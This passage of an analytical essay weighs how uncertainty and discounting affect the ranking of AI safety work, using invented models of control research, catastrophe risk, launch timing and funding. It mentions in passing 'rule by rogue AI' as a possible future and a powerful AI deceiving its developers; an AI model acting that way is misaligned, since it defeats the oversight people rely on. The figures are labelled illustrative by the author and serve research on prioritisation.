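Greaves and MacAskill reply that unawareness is much like ordinary ignorance. We always lack facts that would change our estimates if we had them, and the rational choice depends on what we know now. DiGiovanni answers that with ordinary ignorance we can at least list the outcomes and trade them off. Greaves and MacAskill are right that the mere possibility of surprise is no reason to abandon a calculation, but someone still has to decide what the missing outcomes are worth, and they don't supply a method for doing so.

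They also deny that reasonable probabilities vary enough to matter. They think no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. That is one life per $100,000, about 22 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Ruling it out therefore does not by itself show that AI work saves more lives per dollar than bed nets on every reasonable probability. DiGiovanni objects that they underrate the chance of the work making things worse.

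Another reply is that our judgments about consequences are at least slightly better than chance. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a later summary of the debate, credits this argument to Lewis. If those judgments were right 55% of the time, a tenth of the value would remain, and a tenth of an enormous benefit is still enormous. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has tested such judgments on the very long run, and that biases could make them right less than half the time. The forecasting record can't settle this. People have beaten the base rate on some questions up to 25 years ahead, but nobody asked them whether the results would be good for the world in the end.

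*A case for ignoring unawareness* proposes that we trust simple, robust arguments over long and fragile ones. This helps more with choosing goals than with choosing how to pursue them. The argument that human extinction would be terrible is short, but the argument that a particular grant makes extinction less likely often has many steps, any of which could have the opposite effect from the one expected.

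### AI safety work that might backfire

DiGiovanni tests the argument on AI control, meaning research into keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. His model has four long-run futures: rule by rogue AI, rule by benevolent humans, rule by malevolent humans, and everything else. To value a project, he multiplies the change it makes to each future's probability by that future's value, then adds up the results. He invented all the numbers to show how easily reasonable-looking guesses reverse the sign of the project's value. In each row below, one assumption changes. The scale of value is arbitrary.

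| What changes | Favourable guess | Result | Unfavourable guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of rule by benevolent humans (rogue AI is worth 0.7) | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of rule by rogue AI | 0.5 points lower | +0.0005 | 0.5 points higher | −0.0045 |
| Rise in the chance of rule by benevolent humans | 0.2 points | +0.0010 | 0.04 points | −0.0003 |

Some of the unfavourable guesses are more plausible than others. Under the one in the top row, rule by benevolent humans is less than a third as good as rule by rogue AI, which few people would accept. But the project in that row already loses its value when benevolent rule is worth about 1.4, twice as much as rule by rogue AI, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans. The rest goes to futures worth nothing or less.

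The middle row is closer to actual disputes in AI safety. DiGiovanni's list of ways that control research could backfire includes speeding up AI capabilities and making companies complacent. Suppose a new method lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points by making systems easier to control. It also makes them more useful, so powerful AI arrives sooner, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The method then lowers the overall risk if it brings powerful AI forward by less than three months, and raises it if it brings powerful AI forward by more.

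It can also be unclear whether slowing down one developer reduces risk. Suppose the leading company has an 80% chance of being first to build very powerful AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is first and 15% if a rival is. The total risk is 11%. If the company slows down and halves its risk to 5%, the total falls only if it keeps more than a 40% chance of being first. At 60% the total is 9%, and at 20% it is 13%. Someone who knows only that the chance would be between 20% and 60% can't tell whether the slowdown helps. If the rivals slow down as well and the company keeps its 80% chance, the total is at most 7%, so an agreement that binds everyone removes most of this doubt.

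These figures are illustrative, but they show that both disputes depend on quantities researchers can study, such as how many months a method saves or how closely rivals follow the leader. Finding out can be worth more than the project itself. Suppose a project has a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good. Funding it now is worth 10 units in expectation. Learning first whether it would help, and funding it only if so, is worth 55. That advantage disappears if the answer depends on something nobody has thought of, or if the chance to act passes during the research.

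### Whether near-term work escapes

Work on harms that AI causes today also has distant effects whose direction is unknown. A law against biased hiring software could give regulators practice that they will need for more dangerous systems, but it could also use up legislators' patience with AI rules or lead developers to move to countries with weaker laws. As with bed nets, the reasons point both ways and we have no common measure for them. If we care about all the consequences, near-term work is just as hard to rank as other work.

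We do know the direction of some effects of near-term work. Some philosophers therefore propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and choosing based on the rest. The law's protection of applicants then counts in its favour, and its unknown effects on later politics count neither way. Chappell reaches a similar view for a different reason, arguing that unknown considerations give us no reason to act either way, so we should act on the known ones. DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who accepts bracketing should arguably give priority to near-term causes.

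It is hard to decide which effects to set aside, because almost any project passes if its supporters may choose how to divide them. If we divide effects by date and ignore everything after 2050, the hiring law looks good. If we divide them by mechanism, a control grant may look just as good, because we can count its intended effect on the systems it protects and set aside its effect on the race between companies.

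Dividing by date does not exclude AI catastrophe either, since one could happen within ten years and kill people alive now. Bracketing would count work to prevent it if we were confident that the work lowers the risk over those ten years. Someone who thinks the work could as easily raise the risk would have to set that effect aside too, and would be left with the hiring law.

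## Three AI interventions compared under each discount

A funder who includes the doubtful effects has to estimate how much good the hiring law and the catastrophe work would each do. Nobody has reliable figures, so the example below uses invented ones. It is meant to show how much of the answer comes from the discount and how much comes from the guesses.

Suppose that three projects cost the same:

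- Project A reduces present harms, for example by stopping chatbots from giving dangerous advice to people in distress. It adds 2,000 life-years a year for the first five years.
- Project B lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in year 10 by one in ten million. The catastrophe would kill 8 billion people with 40 years left each, a loss of 320 billion life-years. B is therefore worth 32,000 life-years, or 800 a year from year 10 to year 50. People not yet born don't count.
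- Project C improves institutions. It adds 500 life-years a year from year 50 to year 1,050.

If a project yields b life-years a year from year t₁ to year t₂, its total is b times the area under the discount factor between those dates:

total = b × ∫ D(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

With a pure time preference of 1.5%, the value Nordhaus used, D(t) is e^(−0.015t) and the totals are

A: 2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.075)) / 0.015 ≈ 2,000 × 4.8 ≈ 9,600

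B: 800 × (e^(−0.15) − e^(−0.75)) / 0.015 ≈ 800 × 25.9 ≈ 20,700

C: 500 × (e^(−0.75) − e^(−15.75)) / 0.015 ≈ 500 × 31.5 ≈ 15,700

The middle number in each line shows how many undiscounted years the project's run is worth. With steadily growing noise, D(t) is 1/(1 + αt), and Bernard's central estimate for Rethink Priorities makes α one sixtieth:

A: 2,000 × 60 × ln(65/60) ≈ 2,000 × 4.8 ≈ 9,600

B: 800 × 60 × ln(110/70) ≈ 800 × 27.1 ≈ 21,700

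C: 500 × 60 × ln(1,110/110) ≈ 500 × 138.7 ≈ 69,300

His fastest steady growth rate, 0.0058 a year, gives an α of 0.107. The table also includes that case, Stern's hazard rate of 0.1%, and a 45% chance that C does as much harm as the good it was meant to do.

| Discount | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 32,000 | 500,000 | C, B, A |
| Pure time preference, 1.5% | 9,600 | 20,700 | 15,700 | B, C, A |
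| Hazard rate, 0.1% | 10,000 | 31,100 | 300,600 | C, B, A |
| Noise, α = 1/60 | 9,600 | 21,700 | 69,300 | C, B, A |
| Noise, α = 0.107 | 8,000 | 8,400 | 13,400 | C, B, A |
| Noise, α = 1/60, and C may backfire | 9,600 | 21,700 | 6,900 | B, A, C |

### Why the order changes

At a pure time preference of 1.5%, a benefit that started today and never ended would be worth 67 undiscounted years of that benefit. Starting in year 50 cuts that to 31.5 years, so C's thousand years count for little more than B's forty. B ranks first because it yields more per year. C falls behind B at a rate of about 1.2% and behind A at just under 2%. A ranks first only above about 4.75%, more than three times Nordhaus's 1.5%.

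A hazard rate uses the same formula, so a hazard of 1.5% would give the same totals. Stern's 0.1% reduces C's value by 40% but leaves it far ahead. If there is also a 2% chance each year that legislators repeal C, it is worth about 9,200 life-years, which is less than A.

Either noise level shrinks C's lead without reversing it, because a hyperbolic discount factor falls slowly in later centuries. Extending C from 1,000 years to 10,000 adds almost nothing at a 1.5% time preference, but nearly doubles its total under the milder noise. Under the stronger noise, A and B are almost level and C leads B by only 60%. A overtakes C when α reaches about 0.22. That is within the range of the forecasting record, since noise in the border forecasts grew at about 0.29 a year. At that rate, A is worth 6,200, C 5,100 and B 3,800.

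The chance of backfiring lowers C's value more than the milder noise does. A 45% chance of equal harm leaves C with a tenth of its undiscounted value of 50,000 and moves it from first place to last. C falls behind B once the chance of harm passes 34%, and behind A once it passes 43%, so small changes to a guess that nobody can check can alter the ranking.

### The wrong discount for B

The milder noise gives B's life-years a weight of 0.86 in year 10 and 0.55 in year 50. That drop is hard to justify, because predicting whether the people B saves will be alive is not much harder for year 50 than for year 10. Demographers know roughly how long people live, and the doubt about whether the work lowers the risk at all applies equally to all forty years.

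That doubt belongs in the figure of one in ten million. If a funder sees a 1% chance that the work lowers the risk by one in 100,000 and a 99% chance that it does nothing, the average reduction is one in ten million. If the funder then notices a 0.7% chance that the work *raises* the risk by one in 100,000, the average reduction falls to three in 100 million. B is then worth 9,600 life-years, slightly less than A even with no discount.

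The next table varies the figure by a factor of ten in each direction. A and C are unchanged and have no chance of backfiring.

| Reduction in risk from B | No discount | Pure time preference, 1.5% | Noise, α = 1/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 3,200 (last) | 2,100 (last) | 2,200 (last) |
| One in 10 million | 32,000 (second) | 20,700 (first) | 21,700 (second) |
| One in a million | 320,000 (second) | 207,000 (first) | 217,000 (first) |

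The harshest discount in the first table reduces B's value by about three-quarters. Changing the assumed risk reduction by a factor of ten has a larger effect, and published estimates of how much a given amount of spending reduces catastrophic risk differ by many factors of ten.

### What governments should pay to protect people alive today

Shulman and Thornley give the best-known calculation of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They worry that arguments based on future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept those sacrifices. So they use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety.

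They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people has about a 1.85% chance of happening in the next decade. On that estimate, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

They list measures such as vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

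1. At least five-ninths of the world's people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. They discount at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates in Circular A-4, and assume that the government pays everything now and the benefit comes only after ten years. This leaves $646 billion.
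4. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes their share about $517 billion.

The measures pass a cost-benefit test even when only living Americans count. The discount rate would have to reach almost 10% before the benefits to them fell to the $400 billion cost. The result is much more sensitive to the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. If the true figure were 0.07, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to picture a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Both figures are considered expert judgments rather than measurements.

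The calculation is also less informative about AI than about pandemics. The items in the budget add up to about $320 billion, at most $10 billion of which is for AI safety and governance. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also gives no weight to future generations and discounts at about 1% a year. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, $85,000. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when faced with a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

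In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the optimal share averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

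These shares look too high by Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs each person about $134,000 and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of spending instead of ten. If we count all ten years, the best share in the main case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, which is below what many AI researchers estimate. It is also worthwhile at a risk of 1% if we count one future generation, which Jones treats as tripling the value at stake. The 1% discount rate hardly affects these results because it reduces values by only a tenth over the decade.

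Jones differs far more from Shulman and Thornley about what money can achieve. The table converts their estimates into the price of the one-in-ten-million reduction that B provides, assuming annual American output of $28 trillion. It also includes Tarsney's deliberately low value and the higher estimate he cites. The last column assumes, as B does, that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, each with forty years left to live.

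| Estimate | Price of a one-in-ten-million reduction | Life-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate cited by Tarsney | $1 million | 32,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | $8 million | 4,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | $40 million | 800 |
| Jones, main case | $1.1 billion | 29 |
| Tarsney's low value | $5 trillion | 0.006 |

The estimates cover somewhat different catastrophes, and an average over a large programme hides its cheapest parts. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, which is far larger than the effect of any discount on B.

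The table also shows how a project can be well worth funding for a government but a poor choice for a donor. At Shulman and Thornley's minimum, a life-year costs about $1,250, which is cheap for a government that will pay $7 million to save one citizen. But on Tarsney's figures, vitamin A supplements provide 10,000 life-years per $1 million, about twelve times as many for the same money. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether a project is worth more than it costs, whereas a donor with a fixed sum wants to know whether something else would do more good. The same comparison applies to Project A, and nobody knows what a life-year costs there either.

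### When to launch superintelligence

B treats an AI catastrophe as a pure loss on a fixed date. But the technology that might kill people could also save them, and developers have some choice over when to launch it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers which launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone now alive will eventually die.

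He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Given a choice between launching now and never launching, people can expect to live longer with a launch if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The long lifespan does nearly all the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

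Waiting makes a launch safer but lets more people die in the meantime. Suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and safety research lowers it at a rate k a year. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and δ pure time preference. The best delay is

t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + δ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Bostrom keeps the chance of dying out of δ because m₀ already covers it. He uses discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. The table applies them to the now-or-never choice, and to a case in which the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year.

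| Pure time preference | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 8 months | 19% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 1.7 years | 17% |
| 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 3.8 years | 13% |

In this model, caring less about the future makes people more cautious, because the risk of dying at launch is immediate while most of the centuries of extra life are far away. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 years and the ordinary 40 years as 18, so there is much less to gain from launching. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately with no discount, but never to launch at 3%.

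Bostrom shows that the effect can reverse if life after a launch is also much better than life before it, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. Life only has to be twice as good to remove the 2.6-year delay in the table and make an immediate launch best at 3%.

These delays depend on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody knows. A short wait is usually best if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, since researchers can then test that system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there, typically for months or a few years. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

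Some of the results are hard to accept even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The now-or-never comparison counts only expected years of life, so it gives the same weight to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people, and few would agree to the latter. Bostrom partly addresses this with a version in which extra years matter less to people who already have many. This version lengthens most of the waits.

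The larger objection is that he leaves out everyone who might live later, an omission he acknowledges and leaves for future work. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding AI up, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Counting later generations would change the answer far more than any rate in the table. If the future holds 100 trillion lives, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley calculated, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. That reduction would then be worth waiting several decades for, even if everybody alive today died before the launch.

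## How forecast uncertainty should change the mix of AI safety work

Bostrom's launch dates depend on ignoring everyone not yet born, and some writers think uncertainty justifies nearly doing so. Hughes (2025), in *Are Children The Future?*, argues that we know so little about life beyond 2100 that we should heavily discount the value of future lives. He starts from the interests of people now alive and their near-term future selves. He supports subsidies for parents because they bring benefits soon, but doubts the case for a large campaign to raise birth rates, since nobody knows how long people will live or how much work machines will do. He also wants less emphasis on existential risk and more on policies with nearer-term goals.

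This is a good argument about birth rates but a weaker one about AI catastrophe. A child born this year will be 74 in 2100, so a catastrophe in 2035 would kill the people Hughes puts first. In the invented comparison of three projects, ignoring everything after 2100 cuts the institutional project from 500,000 life-years to 12,000 but leaves the catastrophe project's 32,000 unchanged. Starting from people now alive also doesn't automatically favour work on present harms, since Bostrom starts there too and ends up asking when to launch superintelligence.

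People who expect an AI catastrophe soon can argue that they don't need to forecast the distant future. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, for example, holds even if it counts only Americans alive today and a single decade of risk. The best objection is that a near event can still be very hard to predict. Forecasters have some track record on ten-year questions about borders and nuclear weapons, but none on AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any.

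### Acting on a probability that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, develop this objection. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all of them fail for extinction by AI:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count.
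- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any we have seen land, because small impacts are common and physics links them to large ones. No such theory covers losing control of an AI.
- **Personal judgment.** In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

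They argue that a good track record would not help much either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Even with a logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

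That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions and that nearly all the questions concern ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. So we can test forecasters on rare events in general, but we would still have to assume that skill at predicting coups or bank failures carries over to AI.

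Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments, though not private funders, using these numbers. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They have since argued for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, whatever their cause.

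Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast. Englander added that if policies should help when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high. Another reader noted that a government that knows the probability of doom still doesn't know how much any policy would change it.

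*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk from AI. It responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that threatens the whole species, Price suggests that the acceptable risk is no higher than that of a commercial flight, very roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

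One worry is that anyone could then stop a project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that this worry doesn't apply to AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those probabilities.

The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. A low bar makes sense for deciding what to study, and a higher one for deciding what to forbid. Shulman and Thornley's figures give a rough idea of how high risk estimates must be to affect decisions. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year over ten years, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $1.2 quadrillion. The table shows how high the risk of extinction over the decade must be for two hypothetical policies to pay for themselves.

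| Policy | Break-even risk over ten years | At the superforecasters' median (about 0.05%) | At the AI experts' median (about 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $10 billion, removes a tenth of the risk | 0.009% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Costs $1 trillion, removes all of the risk | 0.09% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The medians are the tournament's estimates for 2100 (0.38% and 3%), spread evenly over the decades. A government can therefore fund the cheap policy without deciding which group to believe, provided that the policy removes a tenth of the risk. But the case for an expensive slowdown depends on the disputed estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

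Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can inform policy. Numerical forecasts also show who has been right about AI progress, which is a good reason to keep publishing them, though such a record is better evidence of AI's abilities than of the damage it might do.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a compromise in which experts state three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. He illustrates the problem with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, and as many as four might. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, which hides how much they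 don't know. Similarly, an expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or, with almost no evidence either way, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

Lohn's numbers (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996) don't settle whether a minister should spend money on AI safety, but they do suggest that any money should go to research. Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, though not uncertainty that comes from chance, as in the roll of a fair die.

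### Learning before committing

Suppose a funder has £10 million and two possible projects. One reduces present harms and will certainly save 10,000 life-years. The other develops a method for controlling advanced AI systems. It has a 30% chance of working, which would save 40,000 life-years, and a 70% chance of only making companies complacent, which would cost 5,000. Funding the control method now has an expected value of

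0.3 × 40,000 − 0.7 × 5,000 = 8,500

so a funder who has to choose today should work on present harms. But suppose that £1 million would pay for a trial that shows whether the method works. The funder could then put the remaining £9 million into whichever project looks better, and get nine-tenths of its benefit:

0.3 × 36,000 + 0.7 × 9,000 = 17,100

| Choice | Expected life-years |
|---|---|
| Fund the control method now | 8,500 |
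| Ignore future risk and fund work on present harms | 10,000 |
| Run a trial that is always right, then choose | 17,100 |
| Run a trial that is right 80% of the time, then choose | 13,600 |
| The same, with a 30% chance that AI arrives before the trial ends | 12,200 |
| Run a trial that is right half the time, then choose | 9,000 |

Running the trial first is better than immediately funding work on present harms if the trial's result is correct more than about 60% of the time. No discount rate could have led the funder to the trial, because discounting only makes the control method look worse.

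Information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. If the method had a 90% chance of working, funding it immediately would be worth 35,500 life-years, while running a perfect trial first would be worth 33,300, so the trial would be a waste of money.

Early feedback is valuable for the same reason. Suppose a research group has five years, and each approach it could try has a 20% chance of working. If it takes a year to find out whether an approach works, the group can try five and has a 67% chance that at least one works. If it takes five years, the chance is 20%. This is a good reason to prefer work that produces results soon, even for someone who gives people in 2500 the same weight as people today. The danger is that researchers will choose problems because they are easy to check, when the most important ones may not be.

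Uncertainty also favours commitments that people can undo. If a law lapses unless legislators renew it, a mistaken forecast does less damage. But a constitutional protection against permanent dictatorship would be useless if the next government could let it expire, so people have to be much surer of its contents before they adopt it.

### Planning for a world like today's

If we don't know what the world will look like when very powerful AI arrives, one way to plan is to assume it will look much as it does now. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, called this nearcasting. The name comes from nowcasting, in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today.

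Karnofsky imagined an AI company whose leaders have good reason to believe they are about a year from building AI that can transform the world. They can delay 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival overtaking them, and most other things are as they are now. Planners then ask what the company should do and which work today would help it most.

Compared with planning for a distant best guess, nearcasting gives planners a scenario detailed enough to argue about and concentrates on early arrival, which would leave the least time to prepare. Planners can also repeat the exercise every year or two and see which conclusions survive, although this is weak feedback. Karnofsky thought any nearcast would later look silly in some respects, because people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. One critic objected to the name because nearcasting lacks nowcasting's record of success.

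The more practical problem is that AI may arrive later, in a different world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord writes that by 2035 other companies might be in the lead, China might make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have passed 10%. A plan built around the companies and politicians of 2026 would then be of very little use.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* links the choice of plan to the path that AI takes. If AI starts improving itself rapidly before it changes the wider economy, it will arrive in a world similar to ours. Preparing to automate safety research is then especially important, and many other problems can reasonably wait until superintelligent AI can help with them. If AI transforms the economy first, it will be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone builds a human-level system, and governments may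 be struggling to keep up. Nearcasting is a good guide to the first path but a poor one to the second.

### Which work to do early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared our view of distant threats to nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will be like or how to prevent it. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or somebody would have done it anyway. Work that produces more people, money, skills or influence avoids this problem, because people can use those resources for whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much if done early.

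Ord made an exception for research whose stages must each build on the one before. A reader added that concrete research also teaches people things they could never have learned by thought alone. The history of AI since then gives Ord some support. Today's language models rely on a design that did not exist in 2014, so methods tailored to that year's systems would have had little application to them.

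In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Ord. He argued that, other things being equal, we should favour earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because extra work brings diminishing returns and more people will probably work on these problems later. He considered it relatively unlikely that AI would come soon, but thought that people might be neglecting the possibility and that nobody would get another chance to prepare for it.

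Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives in three years, by which time researchers will have put in a total of 3,000 years of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives in fifteen, after a growing field has put in 30,000. If every doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra year of work has a value in proportion to

early arrival: 0.2 / 3,000 = 0.000067

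late arrival: 0.8 / 30,000 = 0.000027

An extra year of work on the early case is worth 2.5 times as much as one on the late case, though the early case is only a quarter as likely. Work on the early case is worth more until the probability of that case falls below about 9%.

Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's arguments are compatible if researchers do different kinds of work for different arrival dates. Specific technical research is best aimed at AI that arrives soon, because we can see roughly what that AI will be like and few people will have worked on making it safe. For AI that arrives late, it is better to train people, build organisations and save money. A single discount rate for uncertainty would reduce the weight given to both kinds of work without helping anyone choose which to do now.

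In his newer essay, Ord also considers whether projects that take years to pay off are still worth starting. He puts the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years from now. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. He sees a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time.

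These figures are very sensitive to the dates. Ord wrote the essay earlier this year, before AI's results in mathematics persuaded people such as Patel to expect faster progress. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of AI transforming the world within five years should expect a book to keep only 40% of its value. For projects like this, a forecast of AI's arrival acts as a very high hazard rate and matters far more than uncertainty about the 22nd century.

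### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

A funder can't spend the same pound on two kinds of work. Critics of research into AI catastrophe also claim that talking about catastrophe does harm by distracting people from what AI is already doing. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about extinction divert attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. A 2023 essay in Noema magazine warned that such headlines could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

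Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this claim that concerns the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style the same across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

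Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's. The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

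| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact, which appeared in the May experiment but not in June. The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

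This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about present harms. But the participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the experiments could not show the effect of years of coverage. They also provide little evidence about how regulators divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited budgets. A minister could remain worried about biased software while assigning all the available staff to a unit that tests for catastrophic risks.

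Some of the apparent competition between near-term and long-term work comes from the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people mix up at least four questions when they use these terms: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. One researcher they cite defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is, so issues raised by an advanced system that arrived next year would count as both.

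These labels lead people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. The two disagreed about whether work on it today was important and likely to help.

The labels also make whole areas of research easy to overlook. Ordinary present-day software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the lasting effects of current AI, along with developments five to ten years away. Discounting by label would give too little weight to both.

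Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with them. The argument is strongest for work that addresses both, such as recording what AI systems do and giving outsiders access to those records. It is weaker for specialised work. A lawyer who spends a year on biased hiring software will learn very little about whether a powerful AI would deceive its developers.

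### What AI agents did in July 2026

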